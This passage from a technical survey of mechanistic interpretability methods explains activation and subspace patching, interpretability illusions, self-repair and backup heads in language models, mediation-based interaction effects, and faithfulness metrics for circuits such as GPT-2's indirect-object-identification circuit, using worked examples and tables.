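Both B states now give the answer A, as a researcher would expect if the added vector represented A. But B1 gives that answer only through n₃, a neuron that is zero on every ordinary state, while B2 gives it through n₁, which A1 also uses. The hidden pathway therefore explains only the change in B1.

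As a check, Grant and colleagues move the altered states to the nearest mixture of ordinary A states. The answer A then disappears, which they take as confirmation that divergence caused it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the check also cancels the change that went through n₁. Both altered states move to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the midpoint of A1 and A2. This midpoint is not itself an ordinary state, and at it all three neurons are zero and the network answers B.

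A patch can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third answer, C, whose score depends on n₃ and on a signal from the context. When the intervention switches on n₃ in B1, a context signal of 0.9 makes the network answer C, but the same signal is too weak to do this from any ordinary state. A researcher who tested the intervention only where the signal was weak would see only the change from B to A. Since nobody can test every context, Grant and colleagues recommend testing several and reporting how far the intervention moved the activations.

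Their remedy, for methods that learn which directions to patch, is to add a training penalty for the distance between the patched activation and a target. The target is a natural activation, or an average of several, with the properties the patched one should have. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the earth mover's distance without making the intervention less accurate. On artificial data with ten classes, training on the penalty alone, rather than on the network's answers, cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007. Both versions produced the intended answer more than 99% of the time, but the directions learned with the penalty worked better on classes that were absent from training. Over 30 training runs, the amount of divergence accounted for 73% of the variance in accuracy on new classes.

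This correlation comes from a very simple setting. The penalty also discourages both harmless and harmful divergence. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller deviation can still switch on a hidden pathway. An average used as a target may be a state the network never enters, like the midpoint of A1 and A2. In the language model, the researchers avoided this by generating a real prompt for each target.

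### Patching along a direction

If features are directions rather than single neurons, researchers need a way to patch a direction. Subspace patching does this. Let a and b be a part's activations on prompts A and B, and let v be a direction of length 1. Patching from A into B along v gives

patched activation = b + (v·a − v·b) v

The result has A's value along v and B's value along every direction at right angles to it.

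Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can succeed in a part of the network that normally has no effect on the task. Suppose the part's state consists of two numbers, (1, 0) on prompt A and (−1, 0) on prompt B, and the output equals the second number. The first number is called disconnected because it differs between the prompts but doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, since changing it would change the output, but it is zero on both prompts.

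Now patch from A into B along v = (1, 1)/√2. The two values along v are 1/√2 and −1/√2, which differ by √2, so the patched state is

(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The output changes from 0 to 1. Patching from B into A gives (0, −1) and an output of −1. The output now depends on which prompt the patch came from, even though the network never reads the number that distinguishes the two prompts.

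| What is patched from A into B | New state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First number only | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second number only | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both numbers (the whole part) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |

Patching along a direction at angle α to the first axis changes the second number by 2 × cos α × sin α, which is largest at 45 degrees. A search for the most effective direction will therefore arrive at an equal mixture of the disconnected number and the dormant one.

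Makelov and colleagues' example adds a third number, h₃, that carries the signal. On input x the state is (x, 0, x) and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Patching h₃ from another input x′ changes the output to x′. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves h₃ unchanged and sets h₂ to (x′ − x)/2, so the output is (x′ − x) + x, which is also x′, and a researcher could not distinguish the two patches by the output alone.

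### The dormant pathway in GPT-2

MLP blocks allow many such mixtures. In GPT-2 small, a block's 3,072 neurons write to a stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activity have no effect on the block's output. Makelov and colleagues studied MLP block 8, which sits between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for it in IOI. Using DAS, Makelov and colleagues searched the block's neurons for the direction that best switched the position signal, which indicates whether the repeated name came first or second. They did the same in the residual stream after layer 8, and tested both directions on names, objects, places and sentence templates that they had not used in training.

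| What they patched | Share of logit difference lost | Prompts on which the model switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons in MLP block 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in block 8 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, minus its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream at the last token | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, minus its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

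A loss above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average. (For the stream, "disconnected" means whatever the name movers' queries ignore.)

Patching one direction in block 8 removes almost half of the logit difference, yet patching the whole block slightly increases it. Removing the direction's disconnected part, which cannot affect anything by itself, also eliminates most of the direction's effect. By contrast, the direction in the residual stream keeps nearly all of its effect without its disconnected part. The S-inhibition heads are the only heads whose output along this direction depends on the order of the names, which fits the job that Wang and colleagues proposed for them.

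Makelov and colleagues then repeated the search in a block with random weights. They kept the real block 8 running and added only the change that patching caused in the random block's output. This had an even larger effect than patching the direction in the real block. Such a direction can therefore exist in a block that has learned nothing about names, as long as the block lies between parts of the network that pass information to each other through the residual stream. The researchers expect similar directions in most MLP blocks in that position.

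They found the same pattern in factual recall in GPT-2 XL, using 40 pairs of facts. For each pair, they learned a direction to patch from one prompt into the other to change the model's answer. For example, patching from "The Colosseum is in" into "The Eiffel Tower is in" was meant to make the model answer "Rome". The patches often worked, but the effect vanished when they removed the direction's disconnected part or patched the whole MLP block instead.

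This also matters for editing facts. The ROME method replaces one fact with another by slightly changing an MLP block's output matrix. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35 such an edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention on a single direction. Without the disconnected part, every one of these interventions scored below 0.001 on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the model is certain of the new fact. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the block stored the original fact. This may explain why earlier researchers could edit facts in layers that didn't seem to store them.

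### Whether these are illusions

Makelov and colleagues call these cases interpretability illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), a group that includes the developers of DAS, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They agree that such directions will be common in MLP blocks, but regard them as facts about how networks represent information. Activations naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore, so a good description of a representation will often include a disconnected part.

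Wu and colleagues' main argument uses the earlier network with state (x, 0, x) and output 2h₂ + h₃. Everyone agrees that h₃, the direction (0, 0, 1), carries the signal there. It splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. They calculate that patching along the second piece alone has only 20% of the original effect. If losing the effect in this way makes a direction an illusion, then h₃ is an illusion even though it carries the signal.

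The 20% arises because the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45, whereas the patching formula assumes a length of 1. Rescaled to length 1, the vector has the full effect and h₃ passes the test. (A footnote in the reply is wrong that rescaling would make the loss larger.) However, the mixture (1, 1, 0)/√2 then passes too, because this network's output depends only on the direction (0, 2, 1), and removing the disconnected part of either candidate leaves that direction. Without rescaling, the mixture keeps 40% of its effect and looks less illusory than h₃, the true carrier. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test fails on this network, although their 20% is not the reason. The result doesn't carry over directly to GPT-2 small, where an MLP block's output depends on 768 dimensions instead of one.

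Wu and colleagues also criticize how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The criticism is strongest for factual recall, where each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts. Such a direction only has to make the model return the other prompt's answer, and it probably wouldn't work for any other fact. The factual recall results therefore show that a dormant pathway can change an answer, but not that a well-designed search would select one. The IOI experiment doesn't have this problem because it used unseen names and templates for testing.

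Wu and colleagues object that the direction in block 8 switched the model's answer on IOI only 4.2% of the time, which they treat as a failure to find anything. They point out that a fall in the right name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% would also count as losing about half the logit difference. That is true, but GPT-2 small starts from a much stronger preference. Its logit difference on these test prompts averages about 3.3, and losing 46.7% of that reduces the odds in favour of the right name from about 27:1 to about 6:1.

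Their own results also suggest that the switching rate is too strict a standard for single parts. When they trained a direction on one layer 8 head at a time, every head scored 0%, including the S-inhibition heads 8.6 and 8.10. Those two heads together scored less than 20%. A low rate therefore can't show that a part is uninvolved, because several parts may each supply a fraction of the signal.

When Wu and colleagues repeated the main IOI experiment, they got almost the same numbers, with a switching rate of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in block 8. They concluded that the MLP activations carry hardly any information about name position, so they largely agree with Makelov and colleagues about where the signal is. The two groups disagree about what a researcher may infer from a patch that works. Makelov and colleagues have shown that a patch can have the expected effect in a part of the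 network that normally contributes little, and the experiment with random weights is hard to explain otherwise.

The results could also mean that block 8 contains two opposing signals that normally cancel. In the example with two numbers, patching along (1, 1)/√2 changes the output by 1 and patching along (1, −1)/√2 changes it by −1, so one could equally describe the part as two active pathways with no net effect. Makelov and colleagues say they cannot rule this out but consider it unlikely, because near-perfect cancellation would have to occur in block after block and because they found the same effect with random weights. They also acknowledge that calling a direction illusory assumes that the boundaries of heads and MLP blocks are meaningful. If one may rotate activations across those boundaries, the illusory direction and the true carrier can exchange roles.

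They recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, because later layers at that position receive everything through it, so no signal can bypass the patch. They also advise checking how a direction gets its effect, for example by finding the parts that write to it. These precautions make it harder to mistake an idle MLP block for part of the mechanism, but they don't keep the network in states it normally enters. The divergence Grant and colleagues measured was in the residual stream.

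## Backup parts, self-repair and interaction

An ablation can mislead even when every state it produces is ordinary, because other parts may make up for the removed part. Philosophers of causation call this problem preemption. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it anyway. Comparing the outcomes with and without her throw therefore suggests that it made no difference, although her rock broke the bottle. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) points out the same pattern in language models.

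A network with two parts can reproduce self-repair. Let the output be Y = p + 0.8q, where p is the primary part and q = 1 − p is the backup. On the clean prompt, p is 1, so q is 0.

| Intervention | p | q | Y | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | |
| Remove p | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Remove q | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Remove p, hold q at its clean value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A researcher who ablated one part at a time would conclude that p matters a little and q not at all. But removing both lowers the output by 1, five times the sum of the separate reductions. Both 0.2 and 1 are correct measurements of p. The output would fall by 0.2 if p alone failed, although p contributes 1 to it on an ordinary run.

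### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers while checking whether they had missed any ordinary ones. They knocked out all three name movers, and to their surprise the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then selected the eight heads with the largest direct effect on the logits after the knockout. Before the knockout, only four of the eight had behaved much like name movers. Two others attended equally to both names and copied both, and the last two mostly followed the repeated name, which is the wrong answer.

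These eight backup heads don't account for all of the self-repair. *Copy Suppression* (2023) compared what every later head contributed before and after ablating the name movers, and attributed 39% of the self-repair to the two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10. These heads lower the score of names that earlier heads promote. When the name movers no longer promote "Mary", the negative heads suppress it less, so its score falls by less than it otherwise would. Unlike the backup heads, the negative heads contribute to the repair without taking over the name movers' job.

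### Self-repair in larger models and ordinary text

Wang and colleagues suspected that backups come from dropout, a training technique that switches off random activations so that the network learns not to rely on any one of them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind language model trained without dropout. Self-repair therefore doesn't require dropout, although dropout may still have encouraged it in GPT-2 small.

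They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured the direct effect, which is the amount the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, and how much that logit fell under resample ablation. In most layers, the logit fell by less than the direct effect. One would expect it to fall by at least that much, since ablation also deprives later layers of information.

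To find out why, McGrath and colleagues recorded every layer's direct effect before and after ablating one layer. In one example, when they ablated attention layer 18, the direct effect of attention layer 20 rose substantially, while those of the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Late MLP blocks that normally lower the score of the top answer also lowered it by less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention contributed more of the response to ablations in early layers, but at layer 23 of 32 nearly all of it came from the MLP blocks.

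The MLP response differs from a backup in Billy's sense because no part takes over another's work. Suppose an attention layer adds 4 to the right answer's logit and a later MLP block subtracts half of whatever the attention layer added, for a net gain of 2. Ablating the attention layer removes the 4, but the MLP block also stops subtracting 2, so the logit falls by only 2. Half of the direct effect seems to have been repaired. In this case, the drop of 2 fairly reflects the attention layer's net contribution, whereas in the example with p and q, the measured drop leaves out most of what p does. To distinguish these cases, a researcher has to check which parts changed and how, as well as measure the amount of self-repair.

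Self-repair also occurs on ordinary text, not only on prompts written for an experiment. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it in Pythia-1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters, on 1 million tokens of its training text. The experiment resample-ablated each head and compared the change in logits with the head's lost direct effect. On the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest, downstream parts of the model partly compensated for the loss of many later-layer heads, leaving a small but noticeable change in the logits. Ablation therefore still detects these heads, but it understates their direct contribution.

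It is unclear why a network would compensate for damage it never suffers in use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training steps occasionally break a part, which would favor robustness, but they have no direct evidence. Some self-repair may need no such explanation. If a head or an MLP block generally keeps the model from becoming overconfident, it will do less whenever the model is less confident, including when an ablation is the cause.

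### What a patching score contains

In statistics, mediation analysis asks how much of a cause's effect passes through a given intermediate variable. Applied to a network, the cause is the change from one prompt to another and the intermediate variable is a part's activation. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, use this framework to work out what activation patching measures. Write Y(x, m) for the output when the network runs on prompt x but the part has the activation it would have on prompt m. With a as the clean prompt and a′ as the corrupted one,

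natural indirect effect: NIE = Y(a, a) − Y(a, a′)

pure indirect effect: PIE = Y(a′, a) − Y(a′, a′)

interaction effect: INT = NIE − PIE

The NIE is the noising score and the PIE is the denoising score. The interaction effect (INT) is the part's effect when the rest of the network is processing the clean prompt minus its effect when the rest is processing the corrupted one. Since NIE = PIE + INT, every noising score includes this interaction. The AND and OR gates that Heimersheim and Nanda used to show how noising and denoising differ are two special cases of it.

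The backup example changes if the backup also needs information from the prompt. Let x be 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, with p = x and q = x(1 − p), so that Y = p + 0.8q = p + 0.8x(1 − p). Noising p lowers Y from 1 to 0.8, so the NIE is 0.2. Denoising p raises Y from 0 to 1, so the PIE is 1. The interaction is −0.8, because the backup can compensate only when the rest of the network is processing the clean prompt.

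Name mover 9.9 shows the same pattern on IOI. Its PIE is 2.58 and its NIE is only 0.29, so the interaction is about −2.3. Despite the word "pure", the PIE is the head's effect while the rest of the model processes the corrupted prompt, not its effect in isolation.

Papers use these names inconsistently, so the formula is a safer guide than the label.

| Comparison | Name in the two papers by Vaidyanathan and colleagues | Name elsewhere |
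|---|---|---|
| Clean run, with and without the part corrupted (noising) | Natural indirect effect | "Total indirect effect" in the work of the statistician Tyler VanderWeele; "total effect" of the part in McGrath and colleagues |
| Corrupted run, with and without the part restored (denoising) | Pure indirect effect | "Natural indirect effect" as the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined it |
| Clean run against corrupted run | Total effect | Total effect |

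### When the interaction is small

Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive an exact expression for the interaction when the metric is a smooth function of the residual stream:

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

Here δ_M is the difference between the part's activations on the two prompts. δ_B is the difference in the bypass, which is everything else that reaches the stream at that point. H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the stream, averaged over the region between the four runs in the definitions. The size of the interaction is therefore at most the product of the lengths of δ_M and δ_B and the largest curvature in that region. In the example, the second derivative of Y with respect to p and x is −0.8 and both change by 1, so the interaction is again −0.8.

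The interaction is zero if the part or its bypass has the same value on both prompts. It is also zero if the effects of changing the part and changing the bypass add, as they do when everything downstream is affine (a linear function plus a constant). If the network is nearly affine between the prompts, the interaction is small. A piecewise linear network can still have a large interaction, because a kink between the prompts, like curvature, can stop the effects from adding. For example, ReLU(m + b − 1) is 1 when m and b are both 1, but 0 when either or both are 0, so the interaction is 1.

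Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the activations of six IOI heads in GPT-2 small from their values on one prompt towards their values on the other, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance. The prompt pair also affected how similarly noising and denoising ranked the heads. The rank correlation was 0.99 for subject–verb agreement, where the corrupted prompt only changes whether a noun is singular or plural. For IOI, it was 0.92 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but 0.51 when that prompt contained three unrelated names.

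### Why the obvious remedies fail

The simplest response would be to rank parts by their denoising scores, which don't include the interaction. The next table compares the two rankings of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, with ranks in brackets. Scores are averaged over 1,000 IOI prompt pairs, in which the corrupted prompts contained three unrelated names.

| Head | Group | Denoising score | Noising score |
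|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.58 (1) | 0.29 (12) |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.09 (2) | −0.47 (142) |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.48 (4) | 0.11 (20) |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 (133) | 1.21 (1) |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.02 (19) | 1.08 (2) |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.00 (63) | 0.54 (5) |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.00 (62) | 0.45 (7) |

Noising ranks name mover 9.6 third from the bottom, because corrupting it raises the logit difference. Denoising ranks it second, but shows almost no effect for the heads that detect the repeated name and pass the signal on. Those heads score low because the corrupted prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John". Restoring an S-inhibition head can redirect the name movers, but the prompt has no "Mary" for them to copy. Zhang and Nanda recovered the full logit difference by denoising the same group of heads, but their corrupted prompt contained both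 names. Denoising a name mover works with either kind of prompt, because its restored output already contains the answer.

Another response is to choose prompts that are closer together, which reduces δ_M and δ_B and so makes the interaction small, but also hides whatever the prompts share. Vaidyanathan and colleagues say that a pair that keeps the repetition and only swaps the names would have missed the duplicate token, induction and previous token heads. Small interactions can also make a method look more reliable than it is. The researchers found very little interaction in transformers that a program called Tracr had compiled from written algorithms. Interpretability benchmarks use these transformers because their mechanisms are known, but a method that works on them may fail on a trained network with larger interactions.

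Researchers can also patch several parts together to measure their joint effect, which the separate scores don't predict. On a task where GPT-2 small must complete a span of years with a later year, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating MLP block 1 lowered the metric by 0.37 and ablating block 2 lowered it by 0.52. Ablating both lowered it by 1.11, more than the sum of 0.89, which suggests that their functions overlap. When parts form a chain, the sum is too high. S-inhibition head 8.6 and induction head 5.5 have noising scores of 1.21 and 1.08, which add up to 2.29, but corrupting both gives a score of only about 1.79, because corrupting the induction head already removes some of what the S-inhibition head would have passed on.

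A group's joint effect equals the sum of the separate noising scores plus one term for every pair, every trio and every larger combination. A group of 26 heads has about 67 million combinations. Testing only pairs would miss some interactions in the IOI circuit. For example, backup head 11.2 has almost no interaction with name mover 9.9 alone (0.01), but its interaction with all three name movers together is 0.60. Corrupting head 11.2 raises the logit difference by 0.36 when the name movers are intact, but lowers it by 0.24 when they are already corrupted. Wang and colleagues found such heads because they had already identified the name movers and could knock them out as a group.

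The same measurements also cast some doubt on the label "backup". Of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers, three (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) have interactions of less than 0.02 with the name movers as a group, so corrupting one of them does about as much damage whether or not the name movers work. This doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues, because they selected the heads by their direct effect on the logits, whereas a noising score also includes the responses of later heads. Those later heads may compensate for a corrupted backup just as they do for a corrupted name mover.

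### Holding the backups still

If the backup's response hides p's effect, a researcher can prevent this by holding q at zero, as in the last row of the first table. Likewise, if we hold fixed that Billy's rock never hits the bottle, the bottle survives when Suzy doesn't throw. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the parts held fixed witnesses, a term from the philosophical and mathematical study of actual causation. For noising, a witness is a part downstream of the patched ones that keeps its activation from the clean prompt. The score is otherwise the same as before.

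On IOI, the backup name movers have an ordinary noising score of 0.74, compared with 0.14 for the name movers. With witnesses pinned, the order reverses, with the name movers scoring 1.16 and the backups 0.60. This agrees with the roles that Wang and colleagues assigned to the two groups. However, the score with witnesses measures what the name movers contribute when nothing downstream can adapt, so it can't predict the effect of simply removing them. Pinning can also create off-distribution states, such as one where the name movers are disabled but the backups behave as if the name movers were working.

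Researchers rarely know in advance which parts are backups, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues average over many random choices of witnesses. They also patch sets of heads instead of single heads, because patching a primary head and its backup together reveals their joint importance without any pinning. Scoring every possible set is out of the question, since 144 heads have more than 10⁴³ subsets. Their algorithm, JuntaLearner, learns which sets are worth scoring:

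1. Give every head an adjustable number, initially zero, that controls how likely the algorithm is to select it.
2. Add random noise to these numbers and select the k heads with the highest totals. Repeat this to get several sets.
3. For each set, choose at random a fixed share of the downstream heads as witnesses. The share can be zero.
4. Patch each set on a batch of prompt pairs, with its witnesses pinned, and measure how much of the logit difference disappears.
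5. Use gradients to adjust the numbers so that sets whose removal does more damage become more likely.
6. Reduce k in stages as training proceeds. On GPT-2 small the usual sequence is 20, 10, 6, 3, 1.

Starting with large sets can reveal heads that matter only in combination, and using smaller sets later helps separate the heads that matter from those selected alongside them. The final ranking uses the gradients from the whole run, scaled so that no single step dominates. A circuit of any given size consists of that many heads from the top of the ranking.

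Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the method on five tasks in each of GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. "Kill" is the damage to the task from patching the circuit, as a share of the damage from patching every head. "Net" is Kill minus the average damage to other tasks. Faithfulness measures how well the circuit works when everything outside it is patched. Each score is averaged over circuit sizes, with extra weight on small circuits.

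| Ranking method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one group of settings per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Noising one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

With one group of settings per model, JuntaLearner is barely better than noising one head at a time. The top row shows a larger lead, but it uses the settings that scored best on each measure, an advantage the other methods didn't have. On GPT-2 small, where researchers have studied backups most closely, the two methods' scores differ by at most a few hundredths on nearly every task. JuntaLearner's lead is clearer on Llama-3.1-8B, where its average scores over the five tasks beat every other method's on all three measures. It took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task there, compared with 97 minutes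 for patching every head separately, but it was the slower of the two on the two smaller models.

The benefit seems to come much more from scoring sets than from witnesses. Starting with large sets and shrinking them improved all three measures on all three models, compared with training on single heads throughout. The settings behind the second row of the table pin no witnesses. Pinning every eligible witness lowered all three scores on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B, while on Qwen3-1.7B it improved net but lowered the other two. The test design may partly explain this, because it leaves all the heads outside the patched set free to respond. A head whose backup fully replaces it looks important when the backup is pinned, but removing it does little damage when the backup is free to respond. Vaidyanathan and colleagues have no settled account of when witnesses help. Their main experiments cover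 only attention heads and leave out the MLP blocks that did much of the repair in McGrath and colleagues' model.

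## Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Scores for single parts don't predict how the parts behave together, so researchers also need to test the assembled circuit as a whole. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for this when they published the IOI circuit, and later tests build on those criteria.

### The three formulas

M is the full model, C is the circuit, and F(C) is the average metric when everything outside C is ablated. F(∅) is the average metric when every part is ablated, and C \ K is the circuit without the parts in K.

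Faithfulness: f(C) = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

Completeness: for every set K of parts in C, |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small

Minimality: for every part v in C, there is a set K of other parts in C for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large

Normalised faithfulness is 0 if the circuit does no better than a fully ablated model and 1 if it matches the full model. Wang and colleagues used the plain difference |F(M) − F(C)|, which is harder to compare across tasks. Hanna and colleagues used the normalised version on the year-span task, known as Greater-Than ("from the year 1741 to the year 17"). Their task metric is the total probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones, and it is 0.81 for the full model and −0.46 with everything corrupted. A circuit that scores 0.175 is halfway between them, so its faithfulness is 0.5, whereas dividing 0.175 by 0.81 would give 0.22.

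To explain completeness, Wang and colleagues imagine a model that runs two identical mechanisms in parallel and succeeds if either works. A circuit that contains only one of them is perfectly faithful. If K is that whole mechanism, removing K leaves the circuit empty, so it fails, while the model still succeeds using the other mechanism. This large gap in performance means the circuit is incomplete.

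The same model shows why minimality allows K to vary. If the circuit contains both mechanisms, removing any single part changes nothing, so every part looks useless. Once K removes one mechanism, each part of the other is essential.

### Scores above 100%

A circuit's faithfulness can exceed 100% if it leaves out parts of the model that oppose the right answer. Suppose some heads add 5 to the logit difference, others subtract 1.5, and the logit difference is 0 with everything ablated. The full model's logit difference is then 3.5. A circuit with only the helpful heads has a logit difference of 5, so its faithfulness is 5 / 3.5 = 143%. This circuit describes the model less accurately than one that also includes the opposing heads.

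The negative name movers in the IOI circuit have this effect. When Wang and colleagues removed one of the two from the circuit, the logit difference was 3.13 or 3.27, depending on which one they removed. Removing both raised it to 4.07, above the full model's 3.56.

### How the IOI circuit scored

The 26-head circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's, which makes the circuit 87% faithful. Wang and colleagues also built a simpler "naive" circuit from 13 of the heads, without any negative or backup name movers. Its logit difference was only 0.1 away from the full model's, probably because its omissions offset one another. Judged by faithfulness alone, the naive circuit is better, even though it leaves out heads that clearly affect the output.

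The completeness test only partly separated the two circuits. There are too many sets K to check them all, so Wang and colleagues searched for sets with large gaps in three ways. They drew sets at random, removed whole groups such as the name movers, and ran a greedy search that built K one head at a time to make the gap large. For the random sets and the groups, the 26-head circuit had small gaps and the naive circuit had large ones. The greedy search found similarly large gaps for both circuits, up to 3.09 for the 26-head circuit, which is nearly as large as the model's entire logit difference.

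One of the greedy sets contained two name movers (9.6 and 9.9), two induction heads (5.5 and 5.8) and a previous token head (2.2). Most of the sets mixed heads from different groups like this, so we can't tell from them what the circuit is missing, but they show that the circuit and the model can behave very differently when the same heads are removed from both.

Every head passed the minimality test, meaning that for some K, removing the head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the full model's value. The test is easy to pass because the researchers could choose a different K for each head. For backup head 9.0, they first removed the name movers and the negative heads. Removing 9.0 as well then lowered the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41.

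### Six choices behind every score

The 87% also depends on how Wang and colleagues ablated the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that define such a test.

| Choice | Main options | Original IOI test |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Layers, heads and MLP blocks, neurons, features | Heads |
| What to ablate | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output | Nodes |
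| Replacement value | Zero, mean, noise, or another prompt's activation | Mean |
| Token positions | Treat all positions alike, or keep each part only where the circuit lists it | Listed positions only |
| Direction | Damage a clean run, or repair a corrupted one | Damage a clean run |
| Where to intervene | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

A comparison of seven earlier studies found that no two had made the same six methodological choices. Some differences are easy to overlook. For example, researchers can test whether a circuit suffices by corrupting everything outside it in a clean run or by restoring the circuit in a corrupted run. In the second test, clean information can leave the circuit and reach the output through parts outside it.

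Miller and colleagues then re-tested three published circuits without changing them. For IOI, ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. Edge ablation at the listed positions best matches what Wang and colleagues claimed about the circuit, and it gave a median score well over 100%. Scores were lower when ablated activations were replaced with activations from other prompts instead of means, and when all positions were treated alike. Using more prompts to compute the means raised the score.

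The second circuit, Docstring, completes the names of a function's arguments in Python documentation. It was found in a small model with four attention layers and no MLP blocks. Under edge ablation, the circuit scored much higher when ablated activations were replaced with their means than with activations from another prompt. Its scores were low when the researchers kept its heads only at the listed positions, which suggests that those heads also matter at other positions in the prompt.

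The third, Sports Players, is a circuit in Pythia-2.8B for recalling whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When the whole model was mean-ablated, accuracy was about 33%, which is chance. When its activations were replaced with those from another prompt, accuracy was 0%, because that prompt always named an athlete from a different sport and the patch carried over the wrong sport. The circuit also scored 0% in the second test. The original study aimed to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find every part involved, so this result doesn't refute it.

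The correct circuit can depend on the type of ablation. For example, Tracr compiled a transformer that computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. The circuit must include this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the positional information, but not under patching from another input, which leaves it intact. Earlier researchers had defined the true circuit by zero ablation but searched for it with patching, and three automatic methods seemed to fail. When Miller and colleagues used patching for both and scored edges throughout, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

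A faithfulness score therefore depends on both the circuit and the test. According to Miller and colleagues, researchers who want the IOI circuit to include whatever makes the model produce a name should use zero ablation. Mean ablation is better for finding the parts that choose between names, given that the model will produce one.

### What an average hides

Even a fixed test can give a misleading average. Take three prompts, with a fully ablated score of zero:

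| Prompt | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0% |
| 2 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 175% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1,100% |
| Average | 2.7 | 2.7 | 425% |

Averaging the logit differences before dividing, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 2.7 / 2.7 = 100%. Averaging the three shares gives 425%. A reader can't tell from either number that the circuit fails completely on the first prompt and overshoots on the other two.

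Miller and colleagues found the same problem in the IOI circuit. Computing a share for each prompt and then averaging gave much higher scores than averaging the logit differences first. The middle half of the scores on individual prompts spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers were in the tens of thousands of per cent. These outliers probably come from prompts on which the full model's logit difference is near zero, because the formula divides by it. The circuit also scored higher on prompts that mention the subject first ("John and Mary … John") than on those that mention it second.

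Large errors in opposite directions can cancel out and produce a good average, so adjusting a circuit to raise the average may only balance the errors without reducing them. Miller and colleagues recommend also reporting the worst case.

### Overlap with a known circuit

Some researchers evaluate an automatic method by counting how many parts its circuit shares with one that people found by hand. Hanna and colleagues showed that a circuit can share most of these parts and still have low faithfulness. The smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-found IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. The corresponding circuit for Greater-Than had a faithfulness of 51%.

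A few connections can matter far more than the rest. Some circuits do nothing without the connection from the embeddings to the first MLP block, but a count of shared parts gives it the same weight as a connection that hardly matters. A circuit can also contain the right nodes without the edges that join them.

Overlap is no more reliable for deciding whether two tasks use the same mechanism. Hanna and colleagues compared a circuit for naming the country of a capital with one for naming the category of a thing (diamonds are gems). Of all the nodes in either circuit, 58% were in both. The category circuit was 61% faithful on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit was only 20% faithful on the category task. A symmetric measure of overlap gives a single value for the pair, so it could not predict both results. Across all the pairs of tasks they tried, node overlap correlated strongly with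 faithfulness on the other task (0.87), mainly because circuits with almost nothing in common fail on each other's tasks. Among pairs with moderate overlap, the amount of overlap predicted little about faithfulness.

### Testing circuits against chance

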